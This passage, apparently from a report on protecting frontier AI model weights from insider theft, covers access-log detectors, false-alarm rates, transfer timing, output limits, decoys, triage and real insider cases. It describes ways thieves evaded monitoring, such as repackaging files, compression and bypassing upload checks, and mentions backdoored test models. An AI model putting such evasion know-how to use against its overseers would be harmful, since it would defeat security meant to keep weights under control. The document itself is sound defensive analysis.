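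They also lack enough data. A false-alarm rate of 0.018% means one false alarm in about 5,600 person-days, or 22 years of one employee's work. Nobody at an AI laboratory has a history that long, so a threshold that strict has to be based on pooled data or on a guess about how unusual a normal day can be.

A peer baseline compares people with others in the same role. It gives a new evaluator a baseline straight away, and it helps avoid false alarms in the week before a launch, when all the evaluators may double their reading. An insider who slowly increases their reads over several months can shift their own baseline but not their colleagues'. The method works badly for people with unique jobs, who are common in research laboratories. A sensible compromise is to raise an alarm on volume alone only when a day's reads are unusual both for that person and for their peers.

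A learned detector is a statistical model that learns normal patterns from the logs and scores each day by how unexpected it is. Thefts are too rare to teach it much, so researchers often train it on normal activity alone, as *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) does. Such a detector can flag combinations that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an unfamiliar program reading a familiar checkpoint at a familiar hour, but reviewers can't tell from its score whether the combination is a theft or a new experiment.

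### What tests on simulated insiders have found

Companies rarely publish the activity logs of real insiders, so most researchers test detectors on the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, which simulates the logins, emails, web visits, file access and device use of an invented company's staff. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), release r4.2 has 1,000 employees and 32.8 million activities. Experts added 7,316 abnormal activities by hand for 70 of the employees. The larger r5.2 has 2,000 employees, including 99 insiders.

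*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) used 76,622 person-days from r4.2, of which 966 were malicious. Fixed rules and thresholds raised about 80 false alarms a day. When the system required several kinds of evidence before raising an alarm, false alarms fell to about six a day. This version caught 81% of the malicious insiders, and 58% of the people it flagged were malicious. Another method raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but caught almost nobody.

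The 58% of people correctly identified can't be compared directly with the 0.2% of alarms that would be correct, because malicious days make up 1.3% of the sample behind the 58% figure. That is 630 times the share at a laboratory with one theft in 50,000 person-days. Six false alarms a day would also add up to about 1,600 in a working year, against a target of nine. The paper calls the CERT data real, which could lead a reader to expect similar results in an actual company.

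A more careful test suggests that some detectors partly measure the wrong thing. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) wrote out each person's day as text and trained a language model on the days of people with no recorded misuse. The anomaly score was how badly the model predicted the text of a new day. That text included what the person did and a profile, with details such as their place in the organisation and simulated personality.

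Angdembay then compared each insider's incident days with the same person's normal days. The incident day scored higher 68% of the time when the score covered all the text, including the person's profile, and 85% of the time when it covered only behaviour. The profile had been adding noise, so a high score partly reflected who the person was. The usual way of testing such detectors hides this problem because 99.53% of the pairs of days it compares come from two different people.

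Even 85% is far below what a laboratory needs. If the scores of normal and incident days followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that kept the false-alarm rate to 0.018% would catch only about 2% of incident days. The detector also has just one chance to catch someone who copies the weights in an afternoon, compared with many when an insider's misuse lasts for weeks.

*Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) examines how the length of an attack affects how it can be detected. Beadles and Cain divided activity from r5.2 into windows of a day or more and trained a neural network to reproduce normal windows. One part of the network covered whether each kind of activity occurred, and another covered how much of it there was. Short attacks stood out mainly because they included activity that normally didn't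 occur. In longer attacks, the amount of activity also helped, but it became less reliable with added noise. This fits the case for watching first-time access to catch a quick theft and running totals to catch a slow one. Beadles and Cain chose the balance between the two parts based on what worked best on the test data, so the detection scores from that step are probably too high.

All these results are limited by their data. Beadles and Cain cite Glasser and Lindauer's warning that synthetic insider data can show whether a detector finds well-defined anomalies but shouldn't stand in for real use. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a competing dataset, points out that behaviour in CERT varies little and that nobody in it gathers data in several stages before taking it. Someone stealing weights might well copy a checkpoint to a scratch directory, compress it, and send it out a week later.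 CERT also predates today's AI laboratories and has nothing like a training job that reads 7 TB after a crash.

A laboratory can learn more by using its own logs to test how many staged thefts a detector catches at a false-alarm rate reviewers can tolerate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of industrial plants, reports its results at a tolerable false-alarm rate instead of averaging over every possible threshold. A detector can have an excellent average and still be useless at the only threshold reviewers could tolerate.

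### The race against time

Over a 10-gigabit connection, transferring the full weights takes about 13 minutes and transferring a four-bit copy takes just over three. CloudTrail's usual delay of up to five minutes is therefore too long for reviewers to stop a four-bit copy sent straight from the bucket. They would have about eight minutes to stop a full copy, which isn't enough if the detector runs every five minutes and a reviewer takes ten minutes to open the alarm. S3's server access log is slower than CloudTrail, too slow to stop either transfer. Records that the cluster's machines send directly to a log server can arrive within seconds, so they give the laboratory the best chance of stopping a copy partway.

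Running the detector more often shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. A detector that checks each of the 200 people every five minutes of an eight-hour day makes 4.8 million decisions a year. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 48,000 false alarms, although many would be repeats about the same job. Keeping the total at nine a year would require a rate of about 0.0002%.

No human can reliably respond within three minutes, so a fast response has to be automatic. The laboratory could cut the connection whenever a large transfer goes to an unapproved address. It shouldn't do this for every alarm from a 1% detector, because that would interrupt innocent work twice a day and somebody would eventually turn it off. Late alarms still have some value, because the laboratory may be able to recover a drive or revoke an account before the thief takes the next model.

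### Limits on what can leave

An output limit caps how much data can leave the place that holds the weights, whoever sends it and why, so it doesn't depend on recognising a thief. It also makes a theft take months, which gives reviewers time to detect it even if the logs and the reviews are slow. The logs show who has been using up the allowance.

RAND gives example limits at three of its security levels. For a four-bit copy of the example model, they work out as follows:

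| Limit | Data that can leave | Time to remove 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a 10-gigabit connection | 4.5 TB an hour | 3 minutes |
| SL3, one server's output | 400 KB an hour | 71 years |
| SL3, one researcher's quota | 1 GB a month | 21 years |
| SL3, 50 researchers' quotas combined | 50 GB a month | 5 months |
| SL4, 5% of the 1 TB model a year | 50 GB a year | 5 years |
| SL5, everything leaving an isolated network | 50 GB a month | 5 months |

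The figures are examples, and they don't fit together well for a model of this size. RAND suggests keeping total output at SL3 below 1% of the weights a year, but fifty researchers using their full quotas would take out 60%. The monthly limit at SL5 also looks loose compared with SL4's. However, SL5 includes SL4's measures, several people must approve whatever leaves the isolated network, and the data must travel on devices that hold no more than a hundredth of the model.

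RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about these limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would barely affect legitimate work. Others thought they wouldn't work and would severely damage legitimate use.

The argument probably depends on what the limit covers. SL3's limit applies only to some ways of working with the weights, and a researcher who runs experiments and exports charts and summary statistics could work within 1 GB a month. SL4's limit applies to every connection, including those that carry answers to customers. For a 1 TB model, a limit of 5% a year allows about 1,600 bytes, or roughly 400 tokens, a second. A single limit of about that size for a whole company would put it out of business. If each of 1,000 servers had its own allowance instead, the company could serve more customers, but a thief who controlled all the servers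 could get a four-bit copy out in less than two days.

Limits also require researchers to change their tools. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives users the full weights, which none of RAND's SL3 arrangements allow outside a physically isolated room or network. A laboratory could start by limiting the connections that carry research results, where the allowance can be small and the disruption is easiest to measure.

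### Decoy checkpoints

A decoy checkpoint is a fake set of weights that nobody has a reason to open. RAND suggests putting one on a poorly secured server that no employee is supposed to use, and raising an alert if anyone touches the files. It includes decoys from SL3 upwards and advises keeping their locations secret from most employees.

Decoys have a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose the laboratory's decoys would catch one theft in five and cause one false alarm every two years. With one theft a year, about 29% of alarms would be real thefts, compared with 0.2% for the 1% detector. Decoys can also trigger an alert at the first file, before the thief has copied much.

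RAND adds that decoys are controversial and that many experts believe they are ineffective. One likely reason is that an insider knows which checkpoint is real. Ortiz loads `step-90000` every morning and wouldn't need to search an unfamiliar server for it. Decoys should work better against an outsider who has taken over an account and is looking around, or an insider who wants another team's model and doesn't know where to find it.

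A convincing decoy needs the right size, file names and format, and a place in a directory where a real checkpoint might be. Storing 1 TB of random numbers costs only about $23 a month. It is harder to decide whether to include the decoy in the laboratory's list of models. If it is listed, a curious researcher or an AI agent told to evaluate every checkpoint may open it, but if it isn't, an insider can compare the list with the bucket and avoid it. Backup programs will read the decoy either way, so the alert has to exclude routine backups without also missing a thief who uses the backup account.

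Each side of the dispute seems right about a different kind of thief. Decoys take little enough effort to be worth using, but a laboratory shouldn't treat a lack of alerts from them as evidence that no insider has copied the weights.

### What happens after an alarm

To triage alarms, or decide which ones deserve a closer look, reviewers check whether the person had approval, which job read the weights, whether that job fits the person's project, and where the data went. A program can collect most of this information before anyone opens the alarm. If each alarm then takes 15 minutes to review, 500 alarms a year take 125 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time.

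Triage can also supply the accuracy that the detector lacks. If reviewers clear 98% of the 500 false alarms and keep the real one, about ten false alarms go forward with it. Close to one in ten of the remaining alarms is then real, a rate that looked almost impossible for the detector alone.

Reviewers should look at the reads themselves and be wary of a learned detector's explanation of its own score. Angdembay tested explanations based on patterns of activity inside a model, called features, that are stronger on incident days. Removing five of these features made the model worse at predicting behaviour, but no more so on incident days than on matched normal days. A reviewer who saw a feature labelled "insider behaviour" would trust the alarm more than the evidence justified.

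Reviewers will end up resolving many of the remaining alarms by asking the researcher a question such as "Did you load this checkpoint at 02:14, and what for?", which takes a minute to answer. If the answer is no, somebody else may be using the account, and the laboratory learns this sooner than it would from the logs. A thief will have a story ready, so reviewers should ask for evidence they can check, such as the results of the experiment.

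Asking someone about a read also warns them if they are guilty, so when the weights have gone to an unapproved destination, it is better to save the records and suspend access before asking. Suspending access would be out of proportion for a read that is strange but looks harmless.

The procedure should keep alarms separate from accusations. Angdembay points to CERT guidance that separates noticing an anomaly from the inquiry that confirms or refutes it, and that stresses confidentiality and written procedures. At the example laboratory, a reviewer could clear an alarm or ask a question alone. Opening an inquiry would require a second person and the legal team, and the employee's manager would be told only if the manager had something to contribute.

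Serious cases may go outside the company. OpenAI referred an employee to the FBI in 2026 over a hidden recording device, and said it had no indications that the person had taken weights (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). Under RAND's SL4, the organisation tells staff in advance how to report suspected illegitimate access to an outside body such as the FBI if a senior official is involved. Without such a route, the people best placed to steal the weights might also be able to close the inquiry.

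Colleagues can also raise alarms. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Making it easy to report concerns may catch some thefts that logs would miss, but it will also bring in reports based on grudges and misunderstandings, which need the same cautious triage.

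Reviewers may be careless, overworked or dishonest, so somebody has to check their work. A second person could recheck one in twenty cleared alarms, chosen at random. RAND also recommends continuing manual checks of a sample of sensitive activity, which can find thefts that raised no alarm. Reviewers shouldn't handle alarms about themselves or close colleagues, and the system should log their own searches.

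A laboratory can test the whole process by staging thefts. RAND's SL3 calls for an outside team to receive employee credentials and try to act as an insider would. If the laboratory stages 20 thefts and its reviewers catch every one, their true success rate could still be as low as 86%, at a 95% confidence level. Showing that they catch 99% would take about 300 staged thefts without a miss, so claims of 99% detection deserve some doubt. The laboratory can measure its false-alarm rate quite well from a year of ordinary work.

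### Limits on use

RAND recommends telling employees that the laboratory monitors their interactions with weights, mainly to deter theft. Employees will reasonably want to know how else the company might use the records, since it could use them to judge who works slowly or to guess who talked to a journalist.

OpenAI has reportedly used access records to look for leakers. Palazzolo's *Source: to catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, a single-source article in The Information, reported that the custom ChatGPT can access Slack, email and documents and compares news articles with access logs. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the tool looks for files and channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The Decoder adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone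 this way. Such a list may include many people who were allowed to open a document but never talked to a reporter.

A company has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks of trade secrets, but a search for leakers would also find an employee who had told a regulator or a journalist that a model was dangerous. Employees who expect this may keep quiet about safety problems and resent the monitoring that protects the weights.

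A whistleblower can trigger the same signals as a thief. Suppose Ortiz suspects that a model has a dangerous ability that the laboratory hasn't disclosed. Ortiz works late, loads an unfamiliar checkpoint several times to make sure, and then resigns in protest. A detector would flag a first-time read outside Ortiz's project, shortly before a departure. The most useful difference is where the data goes, because somebody who wants to report a danger needs test results and documents and has little use for a terabyte of weights.

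For the same reason, the laboratory could strictly limit the log's use without losing much security. It could use the records of weight reads only to investigate the theft or misuse of weights, keep them out of any tool that searches for the sources of news stories, and bar managers from using them to judge performance. Any other use would need written approval from someone outside the security team, with the reason on file.

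If the person under inquiry has raised a safety concern, a reviewer who doesn't report to the executives named in the complaint should examine the alarm that started the inquiry and decide whether to proceed. If the alarm came after the complaint, the reviewer should also check whether the detector would have flagged a colleague for the same reads.

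## What have real insider cases shown about access records?

The best-documented insider cases at AI and self-driving companies involve documents, code, designs and, in one case, a hidden recorder. None involves model weights, but the cases still show how employers discover insiders and how much their logs help.

| Person and employer | What the case concerns | From first act to discovery | What exposed it | Status |
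|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Documents about AI data centres | 19 months | News of a pitch to investors | Convicted of stealing trade secrets; appealing |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Source code, according to xAI | 17 days | A routine review of security logs | Allegations in a lawsuit |
| Anthony Levandowski, Google's self-driving project | Design files | About a year | A supplier's misdirected email, according to the company | Pleaded guilty to one count; pardoned |
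| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | An audio recorder | 2 days | Staff found the device | Charged; contesting the case |

### Nineteen months at Google

Ding was an engineer on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, so he had permission to open the documents he copied. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google logged file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also collected badge scans, login addresses and two-factor records in a database that software and human analysts checked regularly.

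Ding uploaded files to a personal account from May 21, 2022, until May 2, 2023. He pasted the contents of Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors told the jury that this bypassed Google's monitoring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Presumably the PDFs raised no alarm because they no longer looked like Google documents. The uploads still left traces in Google's records, which investigators eventually found.

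A terabyte of weights is too large to paste into a notes app, but a thief can disguise a checkpoint by compressing it and renaming the files. An alarm that looks for familiar file names or formats would miss it, although it is harder to hide where the files are being sent.

Prosecutors found more copied files as the case went on. They counted more than 500 in the first indictment and more than 1,000 a year later, in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. The government's final count was 1,255 documents, totaling an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. A laboratory should probably treat its first estimate of what an insider took as a minimum.

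### The alarm that Google did catch

On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files, this time to a second personal account. Google noticed. On December 8, he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and he didn't mention the earlier uploads.

Google already had records of those uploads, but it found them only three weeks later. On December 29 it learned that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. The Wire China reports that this came from a tip. Google then locked his laptop remotely and searched his past network activity, which revealed the year of uploads.

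The delay gave Ding time to download the stolen documents to his own computer. According to the trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he did so less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, and therefore after the investigator had questioned him. An earlier search might not have stopped him, because the files were already in his personal account, but Google could have called the FBI sooner.

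A laboratory can avoid this mistake by requiring reviewers to search all of a person's log records, not just those from the day of the alarm, whenever an alarm turns out to involve a real transfer to an unapproved place. For the example laboratory, searching 19 months of weight reads would cost less than $20.

The search works only if the old entries still exist. Ding's first upload was 587 days old when Google found it. If Google had kept log entries for only 12 months, it would have lost those for roughly the first seven months of uploads. Google needed the log to discover the uploads, but the prosecution didn't depend entirely on it, because the FBI later recovered the files from Ding's account with a search warrant.

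Ding's badge also produced false records. A colleague scanned it at Google's offices on December 4, 6 and 8, while Ding was in China, according to the indictment as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Google had an alarm for employees whose badge and login appeared in different places, but a badge scan shows only where the badge was. Security staff discovered the colleague's scans by watching camera footage from the entrance. Logs of a service account shared by a team similarly don't show which person used it, and most compute clusters have no camera footage to check them against.

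### What the logs could not settle at trial

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The defence's opening statement focused on the documents' value. Ding's lawyer argued that Google had published much of the technology in patents and had marked even a cartoon "Confidential".

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions, finding insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. At an earlier hearing, Chhabria had said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April 2023 from what he did that September or October. The prosecution could date the uploads, but the dates didn't show what Ding was planning at the time.

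Ding's theft convictions stand. Chhabria sentenced him on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

### A log review at xAI

Xuechen Li was one of the first engineers at xAI, the company that makes the Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25, 2025. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI, and his last day was August 1. xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers.

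Seventeen days is far better than 19 months, and no outside tip was involved. But by then Li had been gone for ten days. A check of his recent activity when he resigned could have found the copying while xAI still employed him and controlled his laptop.

xAI also alleges that Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them and deleted his browser history and system logs. If so, the deletions failed to hide the copying, because the security software had its own record.

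According to xAI, Li admitted taking the files in meetings and in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present. He had earlier signed a certificate that he had returned everything, and Ding signed a similar statement for Google. Such assurances may help an employer in court, but they are poor evidence that the data is gone. xAI says it later examined Li's devices and found accounts he hadn't disclosed. It also says he had changed the password of the most important account on the day xAI first wrote to him.

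In the original complaint, xAI described the stolen material only in general terms. It later alleged that Li had uploaded all of Grok's source code to personal iCloud and GitHub accounts, according to a summary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden.

xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. The ruling doesn't decide whether Li copied the files. It does show a limit of any access record, which can follow data to the edge of a company's network but can't show who used it afterwards.

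### Waymo's design server

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. He left in January 2016 and co-founded a company that Uber agreed to buy that summer. In a February 2017 complaint, Waymo alleged that six weeks before resigning he had installed special software to reach a design server and downloaded more than 14,000 files (9.7 GB). It also alleged that he connected a memory card reader to his laptop for eight hours and then wiped the laptop.

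Waymo said a supplier had accidentally copied it on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled its own. By then, Waymo's investigators could reconstruct the downloads in detail, but Levandowski had been gone for about a year. If Waymo's account is right, an engineer used an unfamiliar server, copied thousands of files and resigned soon afterwards. These useful signals were available from the start, but nobody looked at the logged evidence in time.

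The server used version-control software, which stores designs together with their history and can copy a whole collection with one command, so the 14,000 files don't necessarily indicate a long campaign. Reviewers of weight logs face the same problem, because the 15,625 entries from one copy of the example laboratory's model reflect a single decision.

Uber settled Waymo's lawsuit in 2018 by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski faced 33 criminal counts and in 2020 pleaded guilty to one, which covered a document that tracked the project's progress but not the 14,000 files. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

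### A recorder behind a television

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff discovered that somebody had plugged a recording device into a television's rear USB port, in a conference room for executives. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), somebody had hidden it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had been an OpenAI engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

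These are allegations, and Alfozan's lawyer called them out of character (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). By late November, Alfozan was free on bond and contesting the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

No log of weight reads would have recorded the device. Prosecutors rely partly on security cameras, which they say showed Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to use. A still from October 5, five days after staff found the recorder, shows a man they identify as Alfozan looking behind the television. If the identification is right, OpenAI gained evidence by not alerting him too soon.

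Prosecutors also cite his use of an AI tool for OpenAI employees. He used it to look for internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. He also allegedly searched for the OpenAI officials most likely to meet Saudi ministers.

Such records can reveal more about purpose than a storage log, because a question typed into an AI tool shows what the person wanted to know. These questions can still have innocent explanations, and keeping them intrudes much more on employees' privacy than keeping a list of the files they accessed.

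### OpenAI's shared code

The same Reuters report describes years of internal warnings about OpenAI's security. Five people familiar with the matter said some staff had raised concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Employees took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

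One complaint was about the monorepo, a single repository that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Its size and complexity may once have deterred people from searching it, but AI agents can now search it for them.

A shared repository also makes access logs less useful. If engineers routinely copy the whole repository to work, the log contains the same entry for someone who needs one file and someone who wants everything. Splitting sensitive projects into separate repositories limits who can read them and makes each read more informative. Splitting up a bucket that holds every team's checkpoints has the same benefits.

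OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and other attackers. It said much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains only part of its code and does not contain the model weights. Two of Reuters' sources said the company had begun to change its approach. One said an executive had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

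The point about weights is plausible, since code repositories are poorly suited to storing terabytes of numbers and most laboratories would keep weights elsewhere. But it is only partly reassuring, because the weights' safety depends on who can read them where they are stored and whether anyone reviews the reads. The critics' account also has limits, since it comes from unnamed sources and partly concerns past practices, some of which OpenAI says it has changed.

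### Two leaks of actual weights

The two best-known leaks of language-model weights began with copies that developers had given to outsiders. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them.

Investigators could have used Meta's download records to list suspects. The leaked collection contained all four model sizes, so they could have started with accounts that had downloaded all four before the leak appeared. That might still have left many people, each of whom would have received identical files. The log also couldn't record what happened after delivery. A researcher might have put the weights on a university server, where a colleague or an intruder copied them.

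Giving each recipient a slightly different copy would help trace a leak. A developer could make tiny changes at ten chosen places in the weights, with two possible versions of each, for 1,024 combinations. That is enough to give each of 1,000 recipients a unique copy. A leaked file would then identify the delivery it came from, though not necessarily the person who leaked it. Two recipients who compared their copies could find the differences and try to remove them, and compressing the weights might also destroy the marks.

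The second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, soon confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said the leaked copy was compressed and carried a hidden watermark.

Mistral could use a delivery log to see which customers had the model, and a separate watermark for each customer to narrow the list to one. Identifying the employee would normally take the customer's own records, because the developer's audit trail ends when the weights are delivered. A developer that hands out weights should therefore require recipients to log reads under individual names, keep the entries and hand them over after a leak.

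### Why a lack of public cases proves little

None of these cases involves an employee stealing a frontier model's weights. A theft becomes public only if somebody notices and discloses it, so the absence of such a case here does not show that these thefts are rare or that laboratories' defences work.

If laboratories noticed half of all weight thefts and half of those became public, each theft would have a 25% chance of becoming public. If three thefts had occurred, there would be a 42% chance (0.75³) that none had become public. Someone who thought no thefts and three thefts were equally likely, and then heard of none, would still give three thefts a probability of about 30%. If only one theft in ten became public, there would be a 48% chance that none of seven thefts had become public.

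Disclosure also takes time. Prosecutors indicted Ding 22 months after his first upload and brought criminal charges against Levandowski more than three and a half years after the downloads. A theft from 2025 could already be under investigation without appearing in any public court file.

The known cases are also a biased sample, probably overrepresenting people who were careless or needed an audience. Ding pitched a company to investors, Waymo saw a suspicious circuit board, and the people behind the LLaMA and Mistral leaks published the files. A thief who runs stolen weights on private machines would leave none of these signs, so reviewers who train only on known cases will learn to catch the easier thieves.

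Counting how often logs exposed a case is misleading for a similar reason. A company that catches an employee copying a checkpoint, recovers the drive and dismisses the person may never sue or call the police. Outsiders wouldn't hear about that case, just as they wouldn't hear about a theft that nobody detected, so the public record can't show what share of weight thefts are detected.

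## Should research checkpoints be logged as closely as production weights?

A laboratory should log reads of a research checkpoint as closely as reads of its production weights if a thief could do as much with the checkpoint. Neither a file's size nor the word "research" in its folder name is a good guide to that. LLaMA leaked from a release for researchers, and the leaked Mistral model was a compressed copy of an old one. Laboratories probably hold far more files like these than production models.

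### What a thief would gain

A research artifact is anything researchers make that carries a model's abilities or sensitive knowledge. The example laboratory's artifacts might include:

| Artifact | Size | What a thief gains | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late training checkpoint | 1 TB, or 7 TB with optimizer state | Nearly the finished model, and a way to continue its training | Continuing takes a large cluster |
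| Version without safety training | 1 TB | The full model with no refusals | Production weights can give a thief the same thing |
| Model trained to misbehave | Up to 1 TB | A working model with a hidden flaw | Often small or weak |
| Compressed copy | 250 GB at four bits | Nearly the full model in a smaller transfer | Some loss of quality |
| Adapter | Often about 100 MB | A new skill or behaviour | Needs the matching base model |
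| Stored activations | 40 GB and up | Material for imitating the model | Can't answer a question |
| Interpretability tools | 40 KB and up | A way to find and change behaviours | Useless without the weights |

The case for equal logging is clearest for late checkpoints. `step-80000` may be nearly as capable as `step-90000`, and often nobody has tested what the earlier checkpoint can do. RAND suggests that a laboratory could apply security measures by default to potentially risky models it hasn't yet assessed, which would cover most intermediate checkpoints.

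Researchers keep versions without safety training so that they can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Stealing such a version instead of the production weights saves a thief little work. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques for making open models resist misuse. Someone who stole the production weights could probably remove the refusals just as easily, so both versions should be logged equally closely.

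Researchers also train some models to misbehave, for example to write insecure code when they see a certain phrase, and then test whether safety methods detect the misbehavior. A thief gains little from a small model of this kind, but logging access to it is still useful. If an engineer loads it into a coding tool by mistake, the log shows which jobs used it.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. If the main model has 100 layers and each passes on 20,000 numbers per token, saving one layer's activations for a million tokens takes 40 GB. Saving all 100 layers takes 4 TB, four times the size of the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British think tank RUSI, puts reading activations and reading weights in one category and rates its risk of model theft as high.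 That category seems too broad for deciding what to log. A thief can run stolen weights immediately but can at best use activations to train an imitation, though activations may also reveal the text the model was processing.

An interpretability tool can be as small as a list of 20,000 numbers specifying the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing a request. Someone who also had the weights could use it to suppress refusals.

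### Why size is a poor guide

The small file most worth stealing is probably an adapter. An adapter's size grows with its rank, which is the number of independent changes it can make to each part of the model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a minimum of 3 million parameters for a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model. That is 6 MB in 16-bit format, so a rank-16 adapter takes about 100 MB. An alarm set at 1 TB would go off only if someone copied out about 10,000 rank-16 adapters at once.

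Very small adapters seem to be enough for skills that the base model already partly has. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adapters with 0.27% to 0.49% of the base model's parameters matched the accuracy of models trained with full reinforcement learning on two sets of maths problems. Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, for a model with 7.6 billion parameters. This raised its average score on six maths tests from 40% to 50%, while full retraining raised it to 55%.

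Teaching a model new knowledge seems to require larger updates. When Morris and colleagues trained on example solutions instead of rewards, they needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance, and got the best results with at least a million parameters, though a million parameters take up only 2 MB.

Suppose Ortiz trains an adapter on hazardous biology data to find out how dangerous an openly available model could become. Anyone can download the base model, so the 100 MB adapter may carry the whole hazardous capability. Harmful adapters already circulate in public. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) tested a repair method on several harmful adapters from a model-sharing hub, including one intended to give risky financial advice and one intended to remove refusals.

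The cost of training an adapter doesn't show how dangerous the adapter is. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites a project that substantially improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning for about $9. A thief who takes a cheap adapter mainly saves the work of collecting the data and finding a method that works. An adapter's training data is therefore the best guide to how closely to log it.

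Full models can also be compressed further than the usual four-bit copy. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards could make it 16 to 100 times smaller. For the example laboratory's main model, that would be between 10 and 63 GB. The main tests used models with only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over exactly to larger models, though they found signs that larger models compress better. If their estimate is right, RAND's minimum tenfold discount is too small.

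### The case for equal logging

A laboratory's access logs are no more useful for catching an insider than the logs of its least-monitored full copy of the model, because an insider who knows which copies are logged can take one that isn't. If an employee can read the main model from an unlogged scratch folder, perfect records of the production bucket won't reveal the theft.

Research access is also harder to narrow than production access. A production server only needs to output text, so engineers can build an interface that never releases a weight. RAND proposes a similar interface for fine-tuning at SL3, which lets researchers run forward and backward passes through the model without seeing the weights. It warns that the code must be hard to abuse, because even a function that returns a single weight can release the whole model if somebody calls it often enough.

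Today's debugging and interpretability software needs the full weights, so researchers who use it will either work in an isolated room or keep access that falls short of SL3. If they keep that access, the log is one of the few safeguards left, which is a reason to log interpretability work at least as closely as production.

RAND's benchmarks are only a partial guide here because they cover research on large trained models, such as fine-tuning, but not research on smaller ones. RAND also sees no value in securing copies of a model that is already public. Neither exclusion clearly fits Ortiz's adapter, which is secret but has a small, public base model. RAND acknowledges that limits on output may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

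A laboratory may also learn too late that it should have logged access to a model. If an evaluation in June shows that a March checkpoint has a dangerous skill, reviewers can check who read the weights in those three months only if logging was on from March.

### The case against

The usual objections to logging research checkpoints this closely are noise and cost. Cost is as weak an objection here as it is for production weights. If the example laboratory's researchers load a 100 GB model 4,000 times a day in 64 MB parts, the reads generate 6.25 million log entries and cost $6.25 a day to log, or about $190 a month.

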